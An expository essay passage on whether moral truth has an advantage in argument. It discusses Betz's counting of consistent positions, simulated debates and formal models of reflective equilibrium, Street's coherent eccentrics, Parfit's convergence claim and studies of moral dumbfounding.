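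Silva Filho reports that Davidson came to think cross-examination clarifies what people mean as well as removing contradictions. *The Significance of Dialogue* (Nakayachi 2026) develops Davidson's idea that our concepts take shape in dialogue. Polus might have gained this kind of clarity by asking Socrates what he meant by "worse". This is a good reason to value cross-examination, but it makes refutations harder to identify. If two people end up using "worse" in a new way, neither may have refuted what the other originally believed.

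### Counting the positions that remain

Betz's method of counting consistent assignments of "true" and "false" turns Vlastos's problem into arithmetic. In the simplest version, each assignment is a position, and each argument removes the positions that conflict with it. Take three claims:

- *p*: You must save the drowning child.
- *r*: Distance is morally irrelevant.
- *q*: You must aid distant strangers.

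There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible positions on *p*, *q* and *r*. The argument "*p* and *r*, so *q*" removes the position of anyone who accepts *p* and *r* but denies *q*.

| *p* | *r* | *q* | After the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | open |
| true | true | false | removed |
| true | false | true | open |
| true | false | false | open |
| false | true | true | open |
| false | true | false | open |
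| false | false | true | open |
| false | false | false | open |

*On degrees of justification* (Betz, 2009) defines a claim's *degree of justification* as the share of open positions in which the claim is true. Before the argument, *q* was true in four of the eight open positions, so its degree of justification was 1/2. Afterwards it is true in four of seven, so the degree rises to 4/7, or about 0.57.

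The same argument makes *p* and *r* less justified. Each was true in four of the eight positions and is now true in three of seven, about 0.43. In Betz's framework, "*p* and *r*, so *q*" removes the same position as "*p* and not *q*, so not *r*" and "*r* and not *q*, so not *p*". This is why people can reverse Singer's argument. They agree with him that one combination of claims is impossible, but disagree about which claim to drop.

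Suppose Singer now argues that if you must save a child from a pond nearby, you must also save one from a pond far away, so distance is irrelevant. This argument, "*p*, so *r*", removes the two positions in which *p* is true and *r* is false. Five are left, and *q* is true in three of them, so its degree of justification rises slightly to 0.6. But *p* is true in only one of the five, so its degree falls to 0.2. If *p*, *q* and *r* are all true, both of Singer's arguments have removed only false positions, but *p* has still lost more than half of its justification.

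Betz also defines a *conditional* degree of justification, which counts only the positions that agree with a claim someone already accepts. For people who have made up their minds about the drowning child, these are the positions in which *p* is true. The share of them that includes *q* rises from 1/2 to 2/3 after Singer's first argument, and to 1 after his second. His arguments are therefore very strong for people who are sure of *p* and rather weak for everyone else.

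Betz argues for believing claims with a high degree of justification because they make a person's overall position more robust against new arguments. After Singer's first argument, *q* is true in four open positions and false in three. Opponents must therefore remove four positions to refute someone committed only to *q*, but three to refute someone committed only to denying it. Someone committed to all three claims occupies a single position, which one argument could be enough to remove.

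Robustness therefore depends partly on how little a position claims. A person who commits to nothing is the hardest to refute, as debaters who only ask questions know. The definition of robustness also doesn't include truth. If every future argument removes only false positions, the true position will still be open at the end, but a true claim can look fragile for most of the debate, as *p* does here.

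### Simulated debates

Researchers can use this framework to simulate debates in which they know which position is true. Betz (2013) uses such simulations in *Debate Dynamics: How Controversy Improves Our Beliefs* to ask whether arguing brings opponents closer to the truth and to each other, and he is hopeful that it does, as his subtitle suggests. His debaters follow four strategies. In Fortify, a debater argues from premises she accepts to a conclusion she accepts. In Convert, she argues to such a conclusion from premises her opponent accepts. Attack is the same as Fortify, and Undercut the same as Convert, except that the opponent must also reject the conclusion. Socrates' argument against Polus is a case of Undercut, since Polus accepts the premises and rejects the conclusion, which Socrates believes.

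Debaters in Betz's simulations who run out of arguments of their chosen type make random ones. *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (Handfield, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) restricts debaters to their chosen type, so a debate can end in stalemate. In the main version, two debaters start from random positions on three claims, and one of the eight possible positions, also chosen at random, is true. At each step, a randomly chosen debater may speak. Every argument has two premises and a conclusion, so it rules out exactly one position. A debater whose position is ruled out moves to the remaining one that requires the fewest changes of mind.

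Losing an argument can take such a debater further from the truth. Suppose again that *p*, *q* and *r* are all true, and that a debater accepts *p* and *r* but denies *q*. When "*p* and *r*, so *q*" removes this position, the debater can accept *q*, give up *p*, or give up *r*. Accepting *q* would make all three beliefs true, but giving up *p* or *r* would leave only one true belief. If they choose at random, they go from two true beliefs to an average of 1.67. A debater who was wrong about everything can only improve, from no true beliefs to one. Across the seven false positions, a first refutation raises the average from 1.29 true beliefs to 1.43. Arguments that remove only false positions therefore bring debaters only slightly closer to the truth on average at first, and the larger gain comes when few positions are left.

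Handfield and colleagues gave their debaters sixteen strategies. The premises can be claims that the speaker or the opponent accepts, or they can include something that one of them rejects. The conclusion can be a claim that either of them accepts or rejects. Debaters could also refuse to argue, which Handfield and colleagues call Exit. Two strategies, which they call *bold*, force the target to change their mind with every argument until they have reached the truth. In one, the debater argues from what the opponent believes to something the opponent rejects, as Socrates does. In the other, the debater argues from their own beliefs to something they themselves reject. Pairs with at least one bold debater tended to end with the most true beliefs. Pairs in which both debaters protected someone's existing position did much worse.

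People may not want to argue boldly, however, because they dislike changing their minds. Handfield and colleagues gave each debater a payoff of

*u* = *w* × *v* − *d*

where *v* is the number of true beliefs they finish with, *d* is the number of times they changed their mind about a claim, and *w* is how many such changes they would accept for one more true belief. The researchers then looked for *equilibria*, pairs of strategies in which neither debater would do better by switching alone.

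In debates that offer four turns on average, debaters with a *w* of 2.5 refuse to argue. On average, half of their beliefs were true by chance, and refusing to argue leaves that share unchanged, although both would have been better off in a debate that challenged them gently. With a *w* of 4.5, one debater argues boldly and the other leaves most of the arguing to the first, which makes the pair somewhat less accurate. With a *w* of 9.5, both argue boldly. Callicles behaves like someone with a low *w*. When he sees that he is about to lose, he stops cooperating, and Socrates has to finish the argument alone.

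Groups in which everyone cares more about truth can end up with slightly fewer true beliefs. This can happen because, for some values of *w*, there is no equilibrium in which both debaters stick to one strategy. Instead, they vary what they do, as in rock, paper, scissors, and each has to keep the other from preferring any one strategy. The more a debater wants true beliefs, the more often the opponent has to argue in ways that frustrate that aim.

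So far, debaters have accepted only arguments that leave the true position open. Handfield and colleagues then let them sometimes accept arguments that rule it out. Once debaters make this error, they can't return to the truth, and more argument can drive both further from it. In long debates with such errors, bold pairs do worse than pairs who argue less, because bold debaters keep going until only one position is left, while others reach a stalemate and stop. When errors are common, refusing to argue is the best choice in much of the range the researchers tested.

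Even a small risk of rejecting the true position adds up over repeated removals. Getting from eight positions to one takes seven removals. If each has a 10% chance of removing the true position while it is still open, the true position will be the one left about 48% of the time. That is much better than the 12.5% expected from random removals, but a listener who accepts the last remaining position will still be wrong more often than right.

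### Why the true position is safe in these models

In the main version of their model, Handfield and colleagues rule out any argument that would remove the true position. They present this as a description of ideal reasoners and a starting point for studying strategy. But the simulations can't be evidence for Socrates' remark that the truth is never refuted, because the researchers built that remark into the rules. The simulations show how quickly different debaters find the truth under that assumption.

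The protection doesn't come from logic in the ordinary sense either. Handfield and colleagues call an argument "valid" if it leaves the true position open, whereas logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion follows from its premises whatever the facts are. "*p* and *r*, so *q*" isn't valid in the logicians' sense. You could accept that you must save the drowning child and that distance is irrelevant, but still deny without contradiction that you must aid distant strangers, perhaps because thousands of other people could do it. Each of the eight positions in the table is consistent, so logic alone rules out none of them.

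To make the argument logically valid, Singer has to add a bridging premise, *b*, that no other difference between the two cases matters. Four claims allow sixteen positions, and "*p*, *r* and *b*, so *q*" rules out one of them. The degree of justification of *q* then rises from 1/2 to 8/15, or about 0.53, compared with 0.57 when the bridging premise was left unstated. With two more disputed premises, it would rise only to about 0.51. People who think that we must save the child but needn't give to charity already deny *b*, so their position is still consistent and the argument doesn't move them.

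Singer can argue for *b*, but those arguments will need bridging premises too. At some point he has to rely on a premise that his listeners accept without argument, and whether they accept it will depend on what already seems right to them. In the village where people think they owe most to those they live among, listeners may reject *b* and accept a rival argument, "*p*, so not *q*", on the ground that duties to rescue apply only among neighbours. If *p* and *q* are both true, the rival argument leads them to reject a true position, and they cannot tell from its form that its conclusion is false.

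The simulations would work just as well for a false position. Suppose a programmer protected the village's position, which is that you must save the drowning child, that distance matters, and that you owe nothing to distant strangers. Bold debaters who accepted only the arguments that left this position open would reach it just as reliably and would refute everyone who disagreed. In a debate about facts, evidence from outside the debate can prevent this. If one side says that $5 will save a child's life and the other denies it, they can look at what charities have achieved with the money. To test *b* this way, they would need a way to check whether a difference between two cases matters morally, which is what they disagree about.

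## Whether consistent people reach the same moral view

The villagers who think they owe nothing to distant strangers are consistent, at least about the three claims in the table. As they think about more cases, they might find conflicts and give up the view, or they might adjust their other beliefs to fit it. If people can make false moral views fit their other beliefs as easily as true ones, consistency gives true views no advantage, however strictly a debate's rules require it.

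### Reflective equilibrium

Philosophers call this kind of adjustment the method of *reflective equilibrium*. A person starts with judgments about cases and looks for principles that account for them. Where the two conflict, the person revises whichever seems less credible, and repeats this until principles and judgments fit. Nelson Goodman described the idea in 1955, for rules of inference. John Rawls introduced the name in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), though Cath (2016), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, notes that Rawls had already recommended essentially the same method.

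The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that Rawls wanted people to start from *considered* judgments, which are made in circumstances that suit moral thinking. In *narrow* equilibrium, a person's principles fit their own judgments. To reach *wide* equilibrium, they must also weigh rival principles and the philosophical arguments for them. A villager in narrow equilibrium might settle on "we owe help to those we live among". To reach wide equilibrium, he would also have to consider Singer's arguments, but he might do so carefully and still keep his principle.

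Singer raised the problem in 1974 that people with different starting points may end up with different systems, each in equilibrium. Freivogel writes in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (2023) that critics have pressed this objection ever since, and that some say the method lets "anything" go. If two systems contradict each other, at least one contains a falsehood, and whoever holds it may have followed the method perfectly.

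### Coherent villains and bad starting points

Sharon Street's 2009 paper *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* discusses what she calls *ideally coherent eccentrics*, imaginary people whose values are bizarre but free of contradiction. One is a version of the Roman emperor Caligula who wants above all to make others suffer. He knows all the facts, reasons without error and accepts nothing that conflicts with this aim. Socrates could not refute him, because no premises that Caligula accepts imply that he should stop. Vlastos's conflict assumption implies that nobody like this can exist. Asking Caligula to universalize may not help either, since, like Hare's fanatic, he could accept being tortured himself.

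The paper's title refers to an example of Derek Parfit's. A man cares about pain as most people do, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. He would rather have agony on Tuesday than a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this plainly irrational. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes an interpretation that Street discusses, on which the man's preferences change at midnight and he spends Tuesday regretting the operation he arranged. His earlier and later preferences then conflict. If he doesn't mind the agony on Tuesday either, his attitudes never conflict, but it is also less obvious that he is in agony or has made a mistake.

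Street's Caligula, a perfectly consistent sadist, is also hard to imagine, because real sadists usually love someone, resent being cheated and fear pain, and an opponent can appeal to those attitudes. Street only needs him to be possible to show that consistency doesn't guarantee moral truth. But true positions could still have an advantage in argument, despite a few perfectly consistent villains, if most false positions were harder to make consistent than true ones.

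Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath's *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010) raises a problem that involves a less unusual psychology. They imagine someone whose considered judgments include the claim that we are morally required to kill at random occasionally. He is calm and well informed when he makes this judgment, and he keeps it as he adjusts his principles and other judgments to fit each other. Kelly and McGrath think that following the method of reflective equilibrium perfectly does not justify his belief. They suggest that people should start only from judgments they are already justified in holding.

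That rules out the random killer, but only because something other than equilibrium has sorted good starting judgments from bad ones. Baumberger and Brun, who defend the method, accept a similar condition. They require that enough of a person's final commitments have some credibility independent of how well they fit together. McPherson (2015), in *The Methodological Irrelevance of Reflective Equilibrium*, argues that the method describes our moral sensibilities and does not explain how we could have moral knowledge. Consistency could favour the truth only if whatever makes some starting judgments credible already favoured it.

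### Parfit and Smith on agreement

Parfit was more hopeful. In *On What Matters* (2011) he claims that people would largely agree about morality if they knew the relevant non-moral facts, used the same concepts, understood the arguments and were free of distorting influences. In many real disagreements, at least one of these conditions isn't met. Fitzhugh, for example, had false beliefs about the people he wanted to enslave. But blaming every disagreement on distorting influences would make Parfit's claim as hard to test as Aristotle's claim that the just side loses only through bad speaking.

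Disagreement among careful philosophers worried Parfit most, and he tried to show that three rival traditions agree about what is right and wrong:

- Kantians should follow the principles that everyone could rationally will.
- Rule consequentialists should follow the principles that would make things go best if everyone accepted them.
- Contractualists, who base morality on what people could agree to, should follow the principles that nobody could reasonably reject.

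Parfit argues that everyone has strong reasons to want things to go best from an impartial point of view, and that no other reasons decisively outweigh these. He infers that everyone could rationally will the rule consequentialist's principles, and he thinks these are very probably the ones nobody could reasonably reject. He concludes that Kantians, contractualists and consequentialists are "climbing the same mountain on different sides".

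Baumann (2018), in *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination*, reports that philosophers from all three traditions accused Parfit of misrepresenting their view. Parfit looked for the best version of each theory and did not aim to stay true to every detail of the original. Because one philosopher revised all three theories, their agreement is not independent, which weakens it as evidence.

Baumann's own objection applies even if Parfit's argument succeeds. All three theories may condemn a broken promise, but they still disagree about why it is wrong. The consequentialist appeals to the results of accepting a rule, and the Kantian to what people can rationally will. Baumann compares this with *underdetermination* in science, where incompatible theories can fit exactly the same evidence. If moral theories agree on every verdict, their verdicts give us no reason to prefer one explanation over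 another. Unless something else does, we have no reason to call any of them true.

Baumann's argument threatens the debate about which theory explains the answer, but a debate about whether to break the promise could still have a true side that tends to win. A realist could also say that something else, such as simplicity, settles which theory is right, though egoism is simple too. Parfit (2017) also argues that some normative truths are indeterminate or imprecise. If two options are only roughly equal in value, ideal judges could fail to agree on a precise ranking because none exists.

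Michael Smith gives agreement a larger role in *The Moral Problem* (1994). On his view, saying that you have a reason to keep a promise means that everyone, if fully rational, would want you to keep it in your circumstances. People who argue about moral reasons therefore presuppose that fully rational people would agree, but arguing on that presupposition doesn't make it true. If fully rational people would not agree, Smith's account implies that there are no moral reasons, as error theorists say. A fully rational Caligula would then cast doubt on everyone's moral reasons, not only his own. Smith has to say that Caligula has made some mistake in reasoning, although Street stipulates that he hasn't.

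### The argument from disagreement

Opponents of moral realism argue that actual moral disagreement counts against moral facts. If such facts existed and people could discover them, they say, careful thinkers would agree more than they do, and cultural differences explain the disagreement better. *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* (2023), a University of Notre Dame dissertation, examines several replies, including that the people who disagree have not used reflective equilibrium. According to the dissertation, the method probably wouldn't bring them to agree, and agreement reached only under ideal conditions would not show that real people can discover moral facts, which is what the reply was meant to defend.

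The dissertation also rejects the philosopher Brian Leiter's argument that philosophers disagree about what we have reason to do because no objective reasons exist. It proposes instead that they disagree because they have different evidence. This is encouraging for moral debate, because people can share evidence. But if the evidence includes intuitions, sharing it may not be enough, because telling an opponent that leaving the child to drown seems wrong to you won't necessarily make it seem wrong to them.

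### A model of one person's reflection

Philosophers have recently begun to simulate reflective equilibrium, which forces them to say exactly how principles and judgments adjust. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, built a model from Betz's theory of positions and arguments. An imaginary person, or *agent*, has *commitments*, which are the claims she accepts, and a *theory*, which is a set of principles. She scores each combination of the two by

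*Z* = 0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness

*Account* measures how well a theory's implications match a person's commitments. *Systematicity* is higher when fewer principles imply more claims. *Faithfulness* falls when the person drops or denies commitments she started with. She picks the theory with the highest score, then the commitments with the highest score given that theory, and repeats both steps until nothing changes.

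In one example there are seven claims. Claim 1 implies claims 3, 4 and 5 and contradicts claim 6. Claim 2 implies claims 5, 6 and 7 and contradicts claim 4. We can give the main claims a moral reading:

- Claim 1: always save the most lives.
- Claim 2: never kill one person to save several.
- Claim 4: flipping the switch is permissible.
- Claim 6: pushing the man is wrong.

The agent starts by accepting claims 3 to 7, so she shares the common view that flipping the switch is fine but pushing is not. Her position is consistent, but neither principle covers all of it.

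Two theories tie for the best score, and she picks one at random. Suppose she picks the theory whose principles are claims 2 and 3. To match it, she rejects claim 4 and now condemns flipping the switch. She then drops claim 3 as a principle, because this lowers account by about 0.007 but raises systematicity by 0.011. She still accepts claim 3 as a judgment, although her theory no longer explains it. Giving up that judgment raises account by 0.007 and lowers faithfulness by 0.006, so she gives it up too. After this, no change improves her score.

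If she had picked the other theory, she would have accepted claim 1 and approved of pushing. Both end states have the same score, so one person with one set of starting judgments can reach contradictory moral views without breaking the model's rules. The result also depends on the weights. If faithfulness had a weight of 0.12 and systematicity 0.53, she would keep claim 3 as a judgment, because giving it up would then lower the score slightly. Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether the right weights depend on the topic, the person or the method itself.

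The researchers then ran the model from 500 random starting points. In 95% of runs, the agent ended with the highest possible score. In 75% of those, her theory implied all her commitments and nothing else, which the researchers call *full* equilibrium. So agents usually become more coherent, but no part of the score measures whether their views are true.

### Two people with different starting points

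Freivogel used the same model to study agreement. He generated 13,000 random sets of arguments about seven claims and gave each set to two agents with different commitments. He set the weights at 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. About half of the 26,000 agents could reach at least one full equilibrium, and he compared only those. Of these 13,621 agents, 10,440 (77%) could reach only one. In 2,444 pairs, each agent could reach only one full equilibrium, and in 648 of those pairs (27%) both agents reached the same one.

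Agreement rose when measured by a weaker standard. Freivogel calls two positions *compatible* if someone could hold both without contradiction. Among pairs who could reach full equilibrium, 7% had compatible positions at the start, and 31% of their possible outcomes were compatible. A starting position that contradicts itself counts as incompatible with everything, so some of the rise may come from people removing their own contradictions rather than moving towards each other. Two people's positions can also be compatible because one of them has no opinion where the other does.

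A separate test started agents from all 2,186 possible sets of commitments, for each of 30 sets of arguments. Typically, about 870 starting points led to full equilibrium, but to only 22 different outcomes. So reflection eliminated most combinations of claims, but for all 30 sets of arguments, every claim survived in at least one equilibrium, and so did its denial. If any of these claims were a moral truth, some agent could reject it and still be in equilibrium.

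Freivogel's results also depend on the weights:

| Account, systematicity, faithfulness | Pairs with the same outcome | Compatible at the start | Compatible at the end | Typical number of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 34% | 18% | 57% | 16 |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 27% | 7% | 31% | 22 |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 31% | 5% | 31% | 32 |
| 0.55, 0.20, 0.25 | 24% | 13% | 30% | 33 |
| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 15% | 13% | 23% | 55 |

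The starting figures differ because different weights let different pairs reach full equilibrium. Agents who care most about systematicity agree most. Freivogel thinks this is because they reject so many untidy theories that they have fewer ways left to disagree. But if Ross was right that morality is untidy, these agents may be agreeing on a false view.

He concludes that reflective equilibrium can justify more than one view, but not every view. He also expects people to reconsider their own equilibrium when they learn that others have reached a different one, which his agents can't do. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (2024) tested four versions of the model over a wider range of settings and found that the results depended too much on the setup to support general conclusions about how well each version performs.

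### One case at a time

Agents agreed much less in a model by Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*. Ten agents classify 32 cases, which differ in which of five features they have. A principle consists of a central case and a tolerance, the share of features on which another case may differ from the central one and still be accepted. There are 128 principles, excluding those that accept every case or none, so two agents who chose at random would pick the same one less than 1% of the time.

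Suppose a rescue has five features: the child is near, in plain sight, in sudden danger, easy to save and without other help. An agent starts with a central case with all five features and a tolerance of 0.2, so she thinks we must help if at most one feature is missing. Then she considers a child who is far away and out of sight, and feels that we must help this child too. She can ignore the intuition, set the case aside for later, raise her tolerance to 0.4, or change her central case. If she changes the central case, she might make the child either far away or out of sight.

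Either change fits the new case, but they lead to different verdicts later. Suppose a later case involves a distant child in plain sight who is in chronic danger. An agent who moved the central child far away accepts a duty to help, because this child's case differs from the central one in only one feature. An agent who hid the central child finds three differences and denies the duty. Agents in this model can never reverse a verdict, so the disagreement is permanent.

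When the ten agents began with different principles, they usually reached nearly ten different equilibria. Starting from the same principle helped, but agents still diverged, and they diverged more when they had more intuitions. They converged well on a few equilibria only when they also had the same habits for resolving conflicts, ranking of features, number of intuitions and order of cases. Baumgaertner and Lassiter think real people are very unlikely to share so much. The different equilibria were also mostly not close to each other.

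Having more intuitions made agreement harder in the simulations, although in science more data usually helps people find the right theory. The main reason is probably that the researchers assigned intuitions at random. There are about 4.3 billion ways to judge all 32 cases but only 128 principles to fit them, so agents with many random intuitions have to keep discarding some, and they discard different ones. Baumgaertner and Lassiter also tried patterned intuitions, with agents inclined to accept only cases with one key feature and to reject only cases without it. This helped when 2% of cases came with an intuition, but not when more than 10% did. However, every principle in the model lets each feature vary, including the key one, so none fits that pattern exactly. The simulations therefore don't show what would happen if people's intuitions mostly reflected a true principle they could state.

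The two models' results differ less than they seem to. Even in Freivogel's model, about three-quarters of the pairs in which each agent had a single possible outcome ended up with different views. Freivogel finds that agreement rises, but he uses a looser standard that lets agents stay silent about some claims. Baumgaertner and Lassiter's agents must classify every case and count as agreeing only if their principles are identical. Freivogel's agents also see all the claims at once, can take back earlier judgments and prefer simple theories. In both models agents reflect alone. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that talking would bring agents closer to agreement, as precedent does for judges. Precedent could do this even if the first judge was wrong.

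### When truth depends on reflection

A consistent person can be wrong if moral truth does not depend on what they would accept, as assumed so far. *Constructivists* reject that assumption. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics*, they think an idealized process of deliberation, choice or agreement determines what we ought to do. In Street's version, as Schwartz and Velasco (2019) quote it, a normative claim is true if it is "entailed from within the practical point of view", roughly the point of view of someone who values things. *Constructivism about Reasons (Part 3)* (2010) summarises an earlier statement of hers, in which a person has a reason to do something if the judgment that they have this reason withstands scrutiny in light of their other normative judgments.

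If Street is right, true moral claims have an advantage almost by definition. Your own values count against any claim that is false for you, so a patient questioner could in principle use them to argue you out of it. This is close to the assumption Vlastos needed. But what is true for you may be false for Caligula. His values support cruelty, so on Street's view he has reason to be cruel. A reader's comment on exapologist (2013) treats this as a possible difficulty for Street's view, and says that part of Street's reply is to set aside certain linguistic intuitions. If you debate Caligula about torture, each of you may be defending what is true for you. An observer can't learn from the result which of you is right, because the calculation of what a win is worth applies only when exactly one side is right.

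Schwartz and Velasco question whose point of view Street means, arguing that even "Ann has reason to buy a calculator" follows neither from Ann's point of view nor from that of a generic agent. Christine Korsgaard, a constructivist who follows Kant, argues that anyone who values anything is committed to valuing humanity, in themselves and in others. If that argument works, Caligula is inconsistent after all, and true moral claims have an advantage in argument against everyone. But she has to derive the contradiction from values he already has, and Street thinks this can't be done.

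Even one person's values may not settle what is true for them. The agent in the trolley example could end up either condemning the switch or approving of the push, depending on a random choice between two equally good theories. In Freivogel's simulations, 23% of the agents who could reach full equilibrium could reach more than one. If moral truth is whatever survives reflection, a constructivist could say that, for such a person, nothing is true about the claims on which those equilibria differ. Neither side of a debate with her about the switch would then be true, so neither could gain an advantage from being true.

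## Moral debates that end in contested intuitions

Whichever theory of moral truth is right, a debater can persuade people only by starting from something they accept. In a factual dispute, that can be an observation, such as a laboratory test when two neighbours disagree about whether their well is polluted. Many moral disputes have no such test. In *Just wrong?*, McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave people, mostly from the Middle East and North Africa, the same story about a man who promises his dying mother that he will visit her grave every week but doesn't. After reading arguments in his defence, 159 people said he did nothing wrong, 44 said he did wrong and that they had a reason, and 22 said he did wrong but they couldn't think of a reason.

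Suppose someone who condemns the man is asked why. They say that he broke a promise. Asked why that matters if his mother will never know, they say that we can wrong the dead. Each answer is another moral claim, and eventually the only answer left is that it just seems wrong. If the other person doesn't share that intuition, the argument ends, and neither has made a mistake that the other can expose. "We can wrong the dead" and "we can't wrong the dead" can each belong to a consistent position. People can apply either claim to themselves as readily as to others, and neither claim needs an ad hoc premise or collapses under questioning. So all four supposed sources of a truth advantage fail here, and the side that shares the audience's intuitions wins.

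Fogelin argued in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (1985) that people can't resolve some disagreements by arguing, because those disagreements remove the conditions that arguments need to work. Henderson (2020) discusses a reading on which the missing condition is common ground. Davson-Galle, in *Arguing, Arguments, and Deep Disagreements* (1992), suggests that such a disagreement can depend on a single proposition, so even two people who agree about almost everything could be unable to resolve it.

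### A dispute about eating pigs

Disputes about eating animals show how far facts can take a moral argument. Singer and Posner (2001), in *Animal Rights Debate between Peter Singer & Richard Posner*, exchanged public letters about the status of animals. Peter Singer is the author of the pond argument, and Richard Posner was an American judge. Someone on Singer's side could argue against buying pork from factory farms like this:

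| Premise | Kind | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pigs can feel pain. | Factual | Their behaviour, their nerves, the effect of painkillers |
| 2. Pigs on factory farms suffer greatly. | Factual | Inspections, records of injury and disease |
| 3. Buying the pork causes farms to raise more pigs. | Factual | Sales and farm records |
| 4. Buyers would be as healthy without it and would lose only the taste. | Factual | Studies of diet |
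| 5. It is wrong to cause great suffering for a small benefit, at least when the victims are human. | Moral | Nearly everyone accepts it |
| 6. Equal suffering matters equally, whatever the species of the victim. | Moral | No agreed test |

Premise 1 is harder to check than the state of a well because nobody can feel a pig's pain, but the two sides can agree on what would count as evidence. Premise 5 is less secure than it looks, because someone who loves bacon may deny that the benefit is small, and no instrument measures how much pleasure makes up for a given amount of pain. Premise 6 causes most of the difficulty.

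Singer argues, in the letters that Slate published, that species is as irrelevant to morality as race or sex, so favouring our own species is a prejudice. An opponent can answer that species matters because humans can reason and pigs can't. Singer's side points out that newborn babies and people with advanced dementia can't reason much either, but their suffering clearly matters. The opponent may reply that they count because they belong to a species whose members normally can reason. Dorf on Law's *Sentience and Honorary Membership in the Club of the Morally Entitled* (2016) calls this counterintuitive, since many people think that a baby's vulnerability gives it a claim of its own, perhaps a stronger one than an adult's. But the opponent may not find it counterintuitive.

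Singer's own case also ends in a contested intuition. He writes that moral concern should stop only where there is no awareness of pain or pleasure and no preferences, so it extends to pigs but not to lettuces. Kagan, quoted in BioEdge, says that one would be "hard pressed to think of anything other than intuition" to support drawing a line at sentience, the capacity to feel.

According to Óscar Horta, Posner took the radical view that only judgments about particular cases are relevant. If a dog were about to bite a baby, and the only way to stop it would hurt the dog more than the bite would hurt the baby, most people would stop the dog. Someone who argues in Posner's way can treat that judgment as a reason to reject premise 6, however plausible the premise sounds. In *Ethics beyond Species and beyond Instincts*, Singer answers that people can go beyond instinct and that theoretical arguments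 can persuade them. That may be true, but premise 6 also depends on what seems right, so Singer still has to explain why people should give up their reaction to the dog and keep the principle.

### Reasons that come after the judgment

The objection gets worse if people don't hold their moral views because of the reasons they give. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, Haidt (2001) argues that moral judgments usually come from quick intuitions, and that people look for reasons afterwards, when asked for them. He compares them to a lawyer defending a client, not a judge. Refuting their reasons then does little to change the judgment, because it never depended on them.

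In Haidt's model, reasoning mostly serves to influence other people, and it works by changing their intuitions. He thinks people can reason their way to a judgment but rarely do. If he is right, a debater wins by making a conclusion feel right, which is possible even when the conclusion is false.

His best-known evidence comes from a story about a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, who decide to have sex once while on holiday. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy the sex, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. In a study from 2000, Haidt and two colleagues read the story to about 30 students at the University of Virginia. An interviewer then argued against whatever reasons the students gave for condemning the pair. If a student mentioned inbreeding, for example, the interviewer pointed out the contraception. The share of students who said that what Julie and Mark did was OK rose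 from 20% at the start to 32% by the end. Many of the others said they couldn't explain why it was wrong but just knew it was. Haidt calls this *moral dumbfounding*, which means holding on to a moral judgment, stubbornly and with some puzzlement, without reasons for it.

In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) suspected that the students did have reasons, and that the interviewer had talked them out of mentioning those reasons. They first asked 24 students to rate how believable the story's claims were, from 0 to 100. On average, the students gave 83 to the claim that the pair would keep their secret, but only 25 to the claim that the relationship wouldn't suffer, and 20 to the claim that there would be no bad consequences for the pair or those close to them.

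The researchers then repeated the interview with 28 other students. Of the 21 who condemned the act, 15 at some point chose the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong, which looks like dumbfounding. Yet all 21 said they couldn't believe the act would have no bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the conflict to 17 of them, all 17 agreed they shouldn't have dropped their reasons about harm. Most explained that they had felt under pressure, or had thought they were supposed to assume that nobody came to harm.

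In a third study, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who really had no reason to object. Of 53 students, 14 believed both that the act was harmless and that breaking a moral norm is wrong only if someone gets hurt. Ten of these 14 had said the act was OK. Interviewers questioned the other four. One dropped her condemnation, one dropped the principle about harm, and one said he had only been reporting what society thinks. The fourth admitted his views conflicted but kept them all, making him the only dumbfounded student among the 53.

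This supports the idea that people respond to reasons. The ten students who had no reason to condemn the act and didn't condemn it are better evidence for that than the figure of one in 53, which is low partly because most of the 53 had some reason available. The two students who revised a belief when they noticed a conflict did what Socrates wanted from the people he questioned, although they resolved the same conflict in opposite directions.

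### Having a reason and acting on it

A person can agree with a reason without having relied on it. In *Reasons or Rationalisations*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues give the example of two friends who decide not to go swimming because it is too much effort. One then remembers that a surfing competition will make the beach crowded, and the other says, "Yeah exactly!", although the crowd wasn't why he stayed at home.

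McHugh and colleagues had 110 people explain their verdict on Julie and Mark in their own words before answering questions about harm. Twenty of them later chose the answer "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason". Excluding everyone who agreed with a reason to condemn the act, as Royzman's team had done, left 14 people, none of whom was dumbfounded. Excluding only people who had both agreed with a reason and mentioned it themselves left 52, of whom eight (15%) were dumbfounded. Of the 22 people who saw nothing wrong with the act, 12 had agreed with a supposed reason to condemn it, so agreeing with a reason is weak evidence that someone's judgment depends on it. But people often can't put their reasons into words, so failing to mention a reason is also weak evidence that it played no part.

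Dumbfounding is not limited to Western students or to incest. In the 2023 research, about half of 181 Indian participants gave a dumbfounded answer to at least one of four stories. That figure overstates how common dumbfounding is because each participant had four chances to give such an answer. The rate for a single story was between 11% and 26%. The highest rate was for pushing a man in front of a trolley to save five people, a case for which philosophers have offered dozens of reasons.

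In *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019) propose that people condemn such acts because they *could* have caused harm. We blame a drunk driver even if he gets home safely, and Julie and Mark may also have been lucky to avoid harm. Across six stories about taboo acts, people who thought harm was more likely also judged the act more wrong, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.64. In five of the six stories, however, disgust correlated more strongly with judgments of wrongness than the perceived risk of harm did.

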